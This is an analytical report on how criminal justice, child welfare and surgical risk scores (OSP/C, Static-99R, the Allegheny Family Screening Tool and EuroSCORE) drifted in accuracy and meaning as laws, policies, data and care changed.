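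### New offences under an old label

In the data used to build OSP/C, a contact offence meant one involving direct contact with a victim, such as rape or sexual assault. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 then introduced offences such as grooming a child, causing or inciting a child to take part in or watch sexual activity, and arranging a sexual offence against a child. The Serious Crime Act 2015 added sexual communication with a child, which applies even if the offender does not intend to meet the child. A person can commit several of these offences entirely online.

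HMPPS guidance on scoring the new offences defined contact as "actual or attempted contact with a live human being", so staff scored most of them as contact offences against children. The reasoning at the time was that someone who tries to get sexual contact with a child may later succeed. Nobody could check how this affected OSP/C's predictions, because all the data used to validate the tool before 2024 predated these developments.

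The guidance made a conviction for grooming add points to a man's score, and made a new conviction for grooming count as the reoffending that the score was meant to predict. For example, a man of 30 whose only conviction is for sexual communication with a child he knew gets 10 points for his age, 10 because he was an adult when convicted and 3 because his offence counts as a contact offence against a child. His total of 23 puts him in the medium band for contact reoffending, but without the 3 points he would be in the low band.

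Emeagi and colleagues tested the scores on 22,231 men with a sexual offence on record who were under probation supervision on 30 June 2018. They checked which offences tended to appear together in the same conviction, then called the newer child offences "indirect contact". Over the next two years, 304 of the men committed a proven contact offence under the official definition. For 154 of them, about half, the reoffending included an indirect contact offence against a child.

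Indirect offences alone accounted for an even larger share of "contact reoffending" among men with low scores. In the low band, 0.50% of men committed a contact offence but only 0.13% committed a direct one, so roughly three-quarters of those counted as reoffending had committed only indirect offences. In the very high band, the rates were 4.31% and 3.78%, so nearly nine in ten had committed a direct offence.

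### Which offences OSP/C could still predict

The C-index of OSP/C for contact reoffending was 0.678, compared with 0.763 in the original validation (Howard and Wakeling, 2021). Emeagi and colleagues found that the weakness varied greatly between types of reoffending.

| Reoffending outcome | C-index of OSP/C |
|---|---|
| Any contact offence | 0.678 |
| Contact offence against an adult | 0.784 |
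| Direct contact offence against a child | 0.666 |
| Indirect contact offence against a child | 0.596 |
| Indecent images of children | 0.452 |

OSP/C ranked men well for offences against adults, but only somewhat better than chance for indirect offences against children. The estimate for direct offences against children is much less certain than the others (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.75) because only 40 men committed one.

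The weights help explain the low figure for indirect offences. Each sanction for a contact offence against an adult adds 5 points, more than any other kind of sanction. Yet when Emeagi and colleagues fitted new models to the 2018 data, men with more of these sanctions were less likely to commit an indirect offence against a child, as were men with more direct offences against children. The best predictor of an indirect offence was an earlier indirect offence. Within two years, 0.41% of men with no sanctions for indirect offences committed such an offence, compared with 2.28% of men with one sanction and 8% (10 of 125) of men with two or more.

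These counts also help test the guidance's assumption that indirect offences lead to direct ones. Of 2,809 men with one indirect sanction, seven (0.25%) committed a direct offence against a child, compared with 32 of the 19,297 men with none (0.17%). If indirect offences usually led to direct ones, this difference should be larger. The men with one indirect sanction also committed fewer contact offences against adults, at 0.28% compared with 0.62%. But two years is a short time and some offences go undetected, so these counts cannot rule out a slower progression.

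OSP/I provides a rough comparison with OSP/C because the legal definition of its outcome changed little. The laws on indecent images date from 1978 and 1988, have changed little since, and covered online images from the start. OSP/I ranked men better in 2018 than in its original validation, while OSP/C became somewhat worse at ranking them in the same service over the same years.

### A rival explanation

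The Ministry of Justice considered whether lower reoffending rates alone could have reduced the C-index. Its appendix compares the 2018 caseload with the 2,728 men in the original validation. The table below adds data from Craik and colleagues' revalidation on the 5,921 men who started a community sentence or left prison in the second half of 2018.

| OSP/C band | Original validation | Starting in the community, 2018 | Whole caseload, 2018 |
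|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7% | 0.80% | 0.50% |
| Medium | 1.9% | 2.01% | 1.39% |
| High | 4.4% | 2.92% | 2.22% |
| Very high | 12.6% | 8.33% | 4.31% |
| All men | 2.3% | 2.16% | 1.37% |

The Ministry's analysts applied the older reoffending rates to the number of men in each risk band in 2018, and the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.72. When they applied the 2018 rates to the men in the original validation, it fell from 0.74 to 0.68. They concluded that reoffending rates had a significant impact on the AUC.

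This calculation explains less than it seems to, because the older rates are further apart as well as higher. In the original validation, men in the very high band reoffended 18 times as often as men in the low band, compared with about nine times as often in the 2018 caseload. Halving all four of the older rates keeps the ratios between them the same and leaves the AUC at 0.72. The AUC fell because the bands' rates moved closer together, which is another way of saying that the score ranked men less well. The results for men starting in the community support this. Their overall rate of 2.16% was close to the original 2.3%, but the C-index of OSP/C among them was only 0.676.

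### Changing the target

HMPPS changed which offences each score covers. OSP/C became OSP/DC (direct contact), which does not count indirect offences in a man's record and is not meant to predict them. OSP/I became OSP/IIC (images and indirect contact), which counts them and is meant to predict them. The points and bands otherwise stayed the same. The 30-year-old in the earlier example drops from medium to low on the contact score and rises from low to medium on the other.

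| Reoffending outcome | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact offence, direct or indirect | OSP/C: 0.678 | OSP/DC: 0.654 |
| Direct contact offence | OSP/C: 0.757 | OSP/DC: 0.760 |
| Indirect contact offence against a child | OSP/I: 0.632 | OSP/IIC: 0.697 |
| Indecent images of children | OSP/I: 0.808 | OSP/IIC: 0.794 |
| Images or indirect contact | OSP/I: 0.754 | OSP/IIC: 0.765 |

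The C-index for contact offences rose from 0.678 under the old arrangement to 0.760 under the new one. Almost all of the rise came from removing indirect offences from the outcome, which made it easier to predict. With that change alone, the old OSP/C reached 0.757, with its points unchanged. Changing how it counted a man's record added 0.003, which is well within the range of chance. Emeagi and colleagues call restricting the outcome "the important innovation" and give clarity for staff as the main benefit of the new counting rule.

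Removing the cases that are hardest to predict from a score's outcome can make the score look better, so this repair should be judged by the results for the cases that moved. OSP/IIC ranked men by their risk of indirect offences clearly better than either of the old scores did. It was slightly worse at ranking them for indecent images, but that difference disappears when staff use the risk bands instead of the finer categories beneath them.

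In the 2018 caseload, the change reduced the number of men in the top two bands for contact offences by 321, from 5,170 to 4,849, but increased the number in the medium and high bands of the other score by 2,086, from 7,362 to 9,448. Among men with a sexual offence on record, the share with an offence for indirect contact with a child rose from 13% in 2018 to 19% in 2022, while the share with a direct offence against a child stayed at 32%. If HMPPS had left OSP/C unchanged, the mismatch between its label and the crimes it counted would probably have grown.

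The analysts also tried a separate 40-point score for indirect offences. Its C-index was 0.761, but they had fitted and tested it on the same men, which tends to inflate the result. When they grouped its totals into low, medium and high bands, it did no better than OSP/IIC. In its policy addendum, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, HMPPS explains that it wanted to keep its tools simple enough for staff to use and expected to have the two revised scores in place within ten weeks. An official response to a freedom of information request, which Statewatch published, describes this update as the one significant change to OASys in the 18 months the request covered.

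### Two verdicts on calibration

The two 2024 reports studied different groups of men and reached different conclusions about whether the risks from OSP/C were accurate. Craik and colleagues found a "very large miscalibration" among the 5,921 men who were just starting in the community. OSP/C predicted that 1.05% of them would commit a contact offence, and 2.16% did. Emeagi and colleagues described the score as well calibrated overall among the 22,231 men in the whole caseload, for whom it predicted 0.95%, and 1.37% did.

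Even for the caseload, "well calibrated" overstates how closely the predictions matched the outcomes. The odds of reoffending there were about 1.45 times the predicted odds. On the scale Craik and colleagues use, a statistically significant gap of that size is a small miscalibration.

The score did better on the caseload because two errors partly cancelled out. OSP/C predicted too few offences, largely because of the new crimes, but like OGRS3 it does not account for offence-free time, which makes predictions for a caseload too high. Among men with less than three months in the community, 2.13% reoffended, almost the same rate as among men just starting their time there. Among men with a year or more, 0.95% reoffended, which happens to equal the average prediction for the whole caseload.

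The new offences can account for all of the underprediction in the caseload. Only 0.73% of the men committed a direct contact offence, fewer than the 0.95% that OSP/C predicted. The score overstated the risk of direct contact offences, the kind of crime its developers had in mind, in every band.

A changed definition cannot fully explain the gaps, however, because OSP/I also predicted too few offences, although the law on indecent images had barely changed. It predicted a rate of 0.84% among men just starting, but the actual rate was 1.50%. Men may have been committing more of these offences, or the police may have been catching more of them, and figures for proven reoffending cannot distinguish between the two. The true gaps are probably somewhat larger than reported, because the researchers stopped counting convictions in November 2022, and sexual offence cases took a median of 769 days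 to get from offence to conviction in the third quarter of that year.

HMPPS argued that the errors did not undermine its use of the scores, since staff manage men by risk band and the scores ranked them adequately. That is reasonable for deciding who gets closer supervision, but the service also adds the predicted percentages to a third figure, for serious violence, to produce a total called the Risk of Serious Recidivism. Staff see only this total. Among men with a sexual offence on record who were starting in the community, it was 1.24 percentage points below the actual rate of 4.49%.

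### Static-99 and its changing tables

Karl Hanson and David Thornton published Static-99 in 1999. It has ten items, including earlier sexual offences, earlier violence, age, and whether any victim was a stranger, unrelated to the offender, or male. They based the reoffending rate for each total score on four groups of men who had left prisons and secure hospitals in Canada and Britain. One group had left an Ontario prison between 1958 and 1974.

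The 2003 edition of the coding rules reprinted those rates. Newer samples then showed lower rates, and in 2009 the developers issued new tables and a revised scale, Static-99R. The revision changed only the age item. The original gave 1 point to men under 25 and none to anyone older. Static-99R gives 1 point to men under 35, and subtracts 1 point from men aged 40 to 59 and 3 from men aged 60 or over. A 62-year-old man who scored 5 on the old scale scores 2 on the new one, so the same total now covers a different group of men than it did in the 2003 table.

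The developers issued new tables again in 2016 and, for routine samples only, in 2021. Routine samples include almost everyone convicted of a sexual offence in a given place. High-risk, high-need samples consist of people officials had already singled out as unusually dangerous, for example by sending them for intensive treatment or considering them for detention.

| Table of five-year rates | Score of 2 | Score of 6 |
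|---|---|---|
| Static-99, 2003 | 9% | 39% (6 or more) |
| Static-99R, routine samples, 2016 | 5.6% | 20.5% |
| Static-99R, routine samples, 2021 | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| Static-99R, high-risk, high-need samples | 11.3% | about 26% |

The change from 2016 to 2021 is almost entirely level drift. The odds of reoffending fell by 19% at a score of 2 and by 17% at a score of 6, and in both tables each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.45. Lowering the intercept of the 2016 formula by 0.2 would reproduce the 2021 figures almost exactly.

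Choosing a different sample changes the estimated reoffending rate far more than using a newer table does. For a score of 2, the high-risk rate is about two and a half times the routine rate, while five years of updating changed the routine rate by one percentage point. The ratio between the two samples falls as scores rise, to about one and a half at a score of 6. This makes sense if officials pick people for reasons that Static-99R does not record. A man with a score of 2 usually gets into a high-risk sample because something else about him is worrying, whereas a man with a 6 may be there because of the record that the scale already counts.

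### The dispute over reference samples

In *Alice in Actuarial-Land* (2010), Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues argued that a table of reoffending rates can be applied to an individual only if the reference sample represents people like him and every study measured the outcome in the same way. They said the norms for Static-99 and Static-99R met neither condition. The samples came from different countries, decades and institutions, and some studies counted new charges while others counted only convictions. Later studies had not reproduced the original rates, and the rate for a given score varied widely between samples. They wanted evaluators to give more weight to clinical facts about the person.

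The developers accept much of this as a description. Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012) combined 23 samples with 8,106 people and found that the reoffending rates for a given score differed greatly between samples. Relative risk, meaning how much more often people with higher scores reoffended than people with lower ones, stayed consistent. The developers argue that this is enough for most decisions. A prison with 50 places on a treatment programme can still give them to the 50 men with the highest risk, even if every predicted rate is twice what it should be.

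The published tables support the reply within routine samples, but support it less when different types of sample are compared. In the 2021 table for routine samples, people with a score of 4 reoffend twice as often as people with a score of 2, but in the table for high-risk samples they reoffend only about one and a half times as often.

Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues (2009) followed 1,928 men whom Texas had screened for civil commitment, using the Static-99 scores that evaluators had given them in their ordinary work. The scale ranked the men less well than it had in most research samples, and they reoffended less often than the published norms implied. Some of the weaker ranking was to be expected, because Texas screens men with more than one sexually violent offence, and they are harder to rank because they resemble one another more than men in a routine sample do. That does not explain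 the low reoffending rates, since men with this kind of record ought to have had higher rates than average.

### What is at stake in civil commitment

About twenty American states and the federal government can detain people convicted of sexual offences after their prison sentences, often with no fixed limit. The state must show that the person has a mental condition that makes further sexual violence likely. Some states define "likely" as more likely than not, and others use looser wording. Both kinds of definition depend on an absolute probability, which is the part of Static-99R that has changed most. Knowing that a man is riskier than 90% of others convicted of sexual offences does not show whether his own chance is above one in two.

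The original table put the 15-year rate for scores of 6 or more at 52%, just above the legal threshold, so an evaluator could cite it as direct evidence that a man met the standard. In the 2021 routine table, the five-year rate for a score of 6 is 17.6%. The workbook that Helmus and colleagues published that year projects that the 20-year rate for a score of 4 is a little under twice the five-year rate. If the same ratio held at a score of 6, the 20-year rate would be about one in three. Prosecutors can fairly reply that all of these tables miss undetected offences and that courts also hear other evidence. But for a man with the same record, the number most likely to impress a jury has fallen from above the legal threshold to below it.

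Evaluators also have some freedom to choose the table. The developers recommend the routine one unless there are strong case-specific reasons to use the other. In court, the state and the defence each hire their own experts. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed evaluators who work on these cases and found that they tended to choose norms that favoured the side that usually employed them. For a man with a score of 2, the choice determines whether the jury hears a five-year risk of about one in 22 or one in nine.

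## What has a child welfare screening score predicted over the years?

Child welfare agencies use risk scores to predict outcomes that they partly decide themselves. A child usually enters foster care only after agency staff investigate the family and a judge orders a removal, so a score that predicts foster care also predicts their decisions. The best documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. At first, its score could predict either a removal from home or a new report about the child. Since late 2018 it has predicted only removal, but the rate of removal at a given score has changed.

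### The older checklists

Before such tools, most agencies that scored families used a short form. The most common is the Structured Decision Making (SDM) family risk assessment. About two-thirds of US states use a version of it, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). A caseworker fills in the form, which places the family in a low, moderate, high or very high risk band.

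California's SDM manual, quoted in Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*, describes the result as the chance that a family "will maltreat their child" over the next 18 to 24 months. But the manual's main evidence that the risk bands differ is how often families in each band are later reported and how often an agency finds that maltreatment took place (substantiation). Both rates can change because people report more readily or caseworkers apply a different standard, even if parents behave the same way.

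Johnson (2004), in *Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model*, compared families' scores on the form with what happened to them afterward. Among families that did not receive effective services, those with higher scores had higher rates of later maltreatment. This supports the form's ranking of families, but a test of one period can't show whether "high" kept the same meaning over the years. The county's review cites McNellan and colleagues (2022), who found very little research behind most of the risk tools used in US child protection investigations, and adds that almost no agency has tested its manual tool on local families. The county is not neutral, since it chose a different kind of tool.

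The review also describes a comparison in California by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), a team that included developers of the Allegheny tool. They built an experimental model from child protection records and compared the 7% of children it ranked riskiest with an equally large group that SDM rated very high.

| Later outcome | Riskiest 7% by the model | SDM "very high" group |
|---|---|---|
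| Foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three more reports | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| Substantiated allegation of abuse | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The model picked out more children who went on to have each outcome. The risk indicated by the SDM label also depends on the outcome. In the last column, half of the "very high" group entered foster care, but only about one in eight had a substantiated allegation of abuse.

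### How the Allegheny score works

Pennsylvania sorts reports about children into two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse as the law defines it, and the county must investigate all of them. General Protective Services (GPS) reports mostly allege neglect, and call screeners and their supervisors decide which of these to investigate. Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's records but had no set method for weighing them. A county analysis found that they declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

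The tool collects records on everyone named in a report, including past child welfare cases, time in the county jail and juvenile probation. It then estimates each child's risk and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The score is a rank, like a COMPAS decile. Each number covers 5% of the children in the development sample, counting a child once for every report, so a score of 20 means the 5% with the highest estimated risk. Among the investigated reports that the developers held back for testing, about 55% of those with a score of 20 led to foster care within two years.

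High scores are more common among reports than among children, because the screener sees only the highest score among the children on a report. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children by design, but in the developers' tests about 24% of reports included at least one child with such a score and met the age rule for high-risk cases.

### Three versions in three years

Version 1 combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose report the county did not investigate would be reported again in that time. The screener saw only the higher score. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a child who scores 12 for foster care and 15 for a new report, so the screener sees 15. A 15 from the foster care model would look the same on the screen.

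Version 2 went live on 29 November 2018 without the second model, which the developers had dropped. That model predicted future reports, so a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same issue. It also tended to score Black children higher, because their overrepresentation was greatest at the reporting stage. Screeners found that the high-scoring calls often did not seem to need an investigation, and a comparison with hospital injuries suggested that the second model added nothing to the first.

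| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Foster care or a new report | Court-ordered removal from home |
| Records added | – | Birth records, current and past allegations |
| Records dropped | – | Public benefits, most behavioural health details |
| Method | Logistic regression | LASSO |
| Top scores | Mandatory investigation at 18 or more, unless a supervisor overrode it | Investigation by default at 18 or more if a child is 16 or younger |
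| Low scores | No rule | Recommendation not to investigate at 10 or less if all children are 12 or older |

LASSO is a form of regression that shrinks the weights and drops variables that contribute little. It kept 126 of 451 candidate variables and had an AUC of 0.76 in the test data. Two other, more complex methods also had AUCs of 0.76. The developers preferred LASSO partly because simple weights are easier to install and maintain. Version 1's published AUC was slightly higher, at 0.77 to 0.78, but it was inflated because siblings could appear in both the fitting data and the test data.

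The developers changed which records the score used because the input data had drifted. Within about two years of the launch, the public benefits data no longer matched the data behind Version 1. Behavioural health services had also changed how they defined and grouped diagnoses, so the live system gave the formula different categories from those in the research data. The developers could not translate between the old and new categories, so the only behavioural health information they kept was whether a person had ever used a service and how long ago.

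Version 2 was still developed on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes two changes after that period. New state rules on who must report suspected abuse took effect in January 2015, and the number of reports rose considerably. That same month, the county stopped erasing reports that the state had removed from its own database. Families scored later could therefore have longer recorded histories than equally troubled families in the development sample.

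Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the same formula to children in GPS reports from 2015–16 and from 2019–20. The share in the top risk category rose from 22.0% to 25.4%, and the share in the two lowest fell from 27.2% to 18.7%. Some of this shift may reflect riskier families, but longer records would also raise scores.

On 23 July 2019, the county launched another version, with new data, re-estimated weights and better handling of late records. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it Version 3 and describe it as the most recent version as of April 2024. It is the latest version with public documentation, and the county's web page doesn't list a version number. If Version 3 is still in use, its weights are more than seven years old.

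In October 2019, the county again changed the policy attached to the score, extending the low-risk rule to scores of 12 or less if every child was at least 7. If a report about a nine-year-old had scored 11 that September, the screener would have seen the number and no recommendation. In November, the software would have set the decision to "screen out", meaning no investigation, unless a supervisor changed it.

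### Removal, involvement or harm?

Allegheny County has given several descriptions of what its child welfare screening score predicts. In 2019, its Department of Human Services wrote that the tool predicted foster care placement. An older version of the department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* refers to the "long-term likelihood of future involvement in child welfare" and to removal from the home. The current page of that name refers to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

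The technical documents support only the first description, and they make it conditional on an investigation. The developers fitted Version 2 to the 45,801 cases, out of 82,211, that staff had investigated, so Rittenhouse and colleagues define the score as the risk of a court-ordered removal within two years if the county investigates. "Future involvement" was a fair summary of Version 1, which also predicted new reports. "Harm" is what the county wants to prevent, but the developers did not fit any version to a measure of it.

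The condition about investigation matters in practice. In 2015–16, before any tool was in use, 12.4% of investigated children in the top risk category were removed from home within 180 days, compared with 7.1% of those in the category whose reports staff did not investigate. Screeners probably chose the more worrying reports to investigate, which would explain part of the gap. But investigation is also the usual route to removal, so two children in equal danger can have different chances of the predicted outcome if staff investigate only one of their reports.

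### A target the agency can move

Suppose 55% of children with a score of 20 enter foster care within two years. The agency then starts supporting some families at home instead and asks for one-fifth fewer removals. The rate at a score of 20 falls to 44%, although the children are in the same danger. Recalibrating the score to 44% would make it predict removals accurately again. If the support at home then failed, more children could come to harm even though the recalibrated score showed a lower risk.

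A rule change in March 2019 similarly affected a related outcome, the share of families accepted for services. Until then, the county automatically opened a case for services if an investigation reached its 60th day. A change in state policy reversed this default, and the share dropped noticeably.

Removals also became less common at every score level. The table below combines Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures for investigated and uninvestigated GPS reports. They scored both periods with the same formula, so the differences don't come from a change in the formula.

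| Risk category | Investigated, 2015–16 | Removed within 180 days, 2015–16 | Investigated, 2019–20 | Removed within 180 days, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.7% |
| Low | 36.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 46.5% | 2.9% | 40.0% | 1.9% |
| High | 51.9% | 6.0% | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 9.7% | 81.9% | 8.2% |
| All | 45.4% | 4.8% | 49.7% | 3.8% |

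The removal rate fell by about a third to a half in the four lower categories but by only a sixth in the top one. The most likely reason is that the county's new default led staff to investigate many more of the top-scoring reports, so more of those children could be removed. Among top-category children whom staff investigated, the rate fell by a quarter, from 12.4% to 9.3%. The meaning of a top score therefore depended partly on how staff responded to it, which also makes it harder to refit the formula later.

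These figures cover 180 days, while the score predicts outcomes over two years. The second period includes the first months of the pandemic, when fewer reports came in and many services closed. The figures are good evidence that the removal rate for a given score changed, but they can't show how much of that change came from changes in policy and how much from changes in families.

### The test against hospital injuries

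Vaithianathan and colleagues checked whether the score reflects more than the agency's own habits by linking the 2010–14 reports to records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use. They compared children in the high-risk group with all the others. They also included cancer as a placebo outcome. Abuse and neglect do not cause cancer, so a score that detects maltreatment should not predict it.

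| Hospital visit for | Odds ratio, all children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High-risk children had 1.46 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury from abuse. Hospital doctors do not decide which children the agency removes, so this supports the county's claim that the score is related to harm. Deaths and near-deaths also rose with the score, by about 0.07 per 1,000 children for each extra point, a small but statistically significant difference.

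For all children together, the placebo result for cancer could be due to chance. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was statistically significant and slightly higher than the one for injuries from abuse. These results do not support the word "only" in Vaithianathan and colleagues' conclusion that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". The score may partly track poor health or how often a family uses the hospital.

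The score was linked much less strongly to injuries than to foster care placement, which reflects the agency's own decisions. In the developers' test data, children flagged as high risk were about three times as likely to enter foster care as other children of the same race. A county that describes the score as a likelihood of "harm" therefore gives staff the impression that it measures harm more directly than it does.

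### Two evaluations from Stanford

In early 2016, Allegheny County hired a Stanford University team to evaluate the effects of its screening tool, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The first evaluation covered Version 1 and used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a change. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, this evaluation had limited power to detect effects but suggested that decisions to investigate had become more accurate, particularly for white children.

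The second evaluation compared 31,379 cases of children in GPS reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county used any tool, with 20,114 from late October 2019 onwards. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for the children's age, race, risk category and history of reports, and for the pandemic. They also looked at CPS reports over the same periods. The county investigates these whatever the score, so the tool should have had little direct effect on them.

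| Outcome after an investigation | GPS, before | GPS, after | CPS, before | CPS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County accepts the family for services | 40.0% | 32.0% | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| New investigated report within 180 days | 18.7% | 22.5% | 15.8% | 19.9% |
| New report leading to services within 180 days | 8.1% | 10.9% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Removal within 180 days | 8.0% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Removals fell by a third after both GPS and CPS reports, so something other than the tool was probably responsible for much of the drop. The same is true of the changes in acceptance for services and in new investigations. The third row is better evidence of an effect, because the rate rose for GPS reports and hardly changed for CPS reports. Among families whose GPS reports the county chose not to investigate, the share with a new report leading to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%. Screeners may have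 become better at identifying which families needed attention, though services are another outcome the agency controls.

The clearest effect was on decisions to investigate. After adjustment, the chance of an investigation rose from 55.8% to 77.2% in the top risk category and fell from 33.0% to 25.5% in the bottom one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool and the policies around it had brought modest improvements. They warned that the three-year gap between the periods, the other policy changes and the pandemic made it hard to attribute the improvements to the tool itself.

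### When the score on the screen was wrong

In the tool's first year, a technical fault made the software show screeners some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing each displayed score with the one the tool should have produced. According to the county's review, they found that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, although nobody had told the screeners the correct scores. Screeners could still read the allegation and the family's records, which presumably led them to a similar judgement.

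The study also found that screeners' decisions matched the risk of removal more closely after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But the test was mild. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports and that the displayed scores were generally close to the right ones. The fault also occurred before Version 2 replaced the highest numbers with the words "High-Risk Protocol" and a default decision. If a child is wrongly scored 19 now, a supervisor has to override that default and give a written reason to prevent an investigation. Supervisors override it fairly often, since staff did not investigate about 18% of children in the top category in 2019–20, but nobody has published a similar test of how they respond when a wrong score triggers the default.

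Evidence from other caseworkers suggests that errors at the ends of the scale would matter most. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it.

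A score's inputs can also be misleading without any software fault. In 2018, the county brought in data entry specialists because delays in recording new reports were making the scores less useful. In early 2019, hundreds of notices of truancy hearings began arriving at the intake office. Staff first treated nearly all of them as reports to investigate, then started to screen them out, and by the summer the notices had stopped reaching call screeners. Version 2 counted a child's earlier reports as a risk factor, so unless someone filtered out the notices, a change in court paperwork could have raised the scores of the children named in them.

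### The audit and the replies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined the tool's design with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats technical choices, such as which records to include, as policy decisions. HRDAG (2023) quotes the analysis as finding that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and offer them no recourse. The behavioural health records were a particular concern because they could mark parents with disabilities as risky. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, lists further criticisms, including "risk by association" and the lack of a way to amend past data.

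The county and the developers defend the tool on the grounds that screeners and supervisors can overrule it and that investigators never see the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that it uses only information that screeners could already look up. In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that the alternative, unaided human judgement, was inconsistent and treated Black and white families differently, and that the tool has reduced racial disparities.

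Rittenhouse and colleagues provide much of the evidence for that last claim, and two of the three researchers helped build the tool. Before the county began using it, a GPS report involving a Black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to be investigated than one involving a white child. The tool reduced that gap by an estimated 3.3 points. Among reports with similar details and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool, which reduced it by 3.1 points.

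The second Stanford evaluation includes later data, and its results are more mixed. Without adjustment, the racial gap in investigation rates doubled, from 6.7 points in 2015–16 to 13.5 in 2019–20. After adjustment for risk category and other differences, it narrowed from 5.0 points to 3.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. Both results can be true if Black children more often have high scores. A rule that sends high-scoring cases to investigation can then widen the overall gap even as staff treat children with the same score more alike. Whether that is fair depends on whether the scores reflect danger to the child or past attention from the agency, and foster care records alone are not enough to tell which.

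None of these replies answers the complaint about permanence. Several of Version 2's risk factors lapse, such as the number of reports in the past 90 days, but the list also includes whether a parent had ever been on juvenile probation and whether an alleged perpetrator had ever been in the county jail. The developers had already removed most of the behavioural health details that concerned the auditors, but they did so because the categories no longer matched, and they planned to bring some back in another form. An "ever" item can also cause drift. Once it applies to a person, it always will, so scores can rise as the county's records cover more of people's lives, even if nobody treats their children differently.

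## Why did hospital mortality scores come to overstate risk?

Scores that predict death in hospital have tended to overstate risk as they age, mainly because care improved after developers fitted the formulas. Death is a steadier outcome than foster care placement, which depends on staff decisions. The clearest case is the logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. By 2011, it predicted about 2.7 times as many deaths in England and Wales as occurred, although it still ranked patients well by risk.

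### How the gap opened

EuroSCORE (European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation) estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after a heart operation, from facts such as age, lung disease, how well the heart pumps and how urgent the operation is. The developers used data on about 20,000 patients from 128 hospitals in eight European countries. *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models* dates the data collection to September–December 1995. The first version, published in 1999, added up whole points because few surgeons had a computer to hand. The logistic version followed in 2003, as EuroSCORE's history of the project explains, once computers could work out the full regression equation. It used the same data, which were by then eight years old.

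The score increasingly overstated risk in national records of 317,292 heart operations, carried out between April 2001 and March 2011 in National Health Service hospitals and some private ones in England and Wales. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mean predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

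Predicted risk rose by 36% and deaths fell by 32%, so both contributed almost equally to the widening gap. Any estimate of how much care improved depends on why the predictions rose. If patients were that much sicker, someone with a given level of illness was about half as likely to die in 2011 as in 2001. If the rise came entirely from fuller record-keeping, that person's likelihood of dying fell by only about a third.

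### Older patients or better care?

Patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 over the decade. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) gives the old weight for age as just over 0.06 for each year past 60, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.06 a year. Ageing alone would therefore have raised the mean prediction from 5.6% to about 6.5%, a little under half of the actual rise.

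But ageing cannot explain why the predictions were wrong, because an accurate score stays calibrated when only the case mix changes. The ratio could fall only if patients with the same recorded facts became less likely to die. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers the UK from 2002 to 2016, helps to test this because it reports results by age band.

| Age | Mean predicted risk, first year | Died, first year | Mean predicted risk, last year | Died, last year |
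|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| 80 and over | 14.2% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 4.4% |

The best evidence of better care comes from the oldest group. Their death rate halved while their predicted risk rose by only 6%, so fuller records can explain very little of the gap between predicted and actual deaths. Surgeons may also have become better at choosing which people in their eighties to operate on, using signs of frailty that the score does not count. That would lower the death rate at a given score even if the operation did not change.

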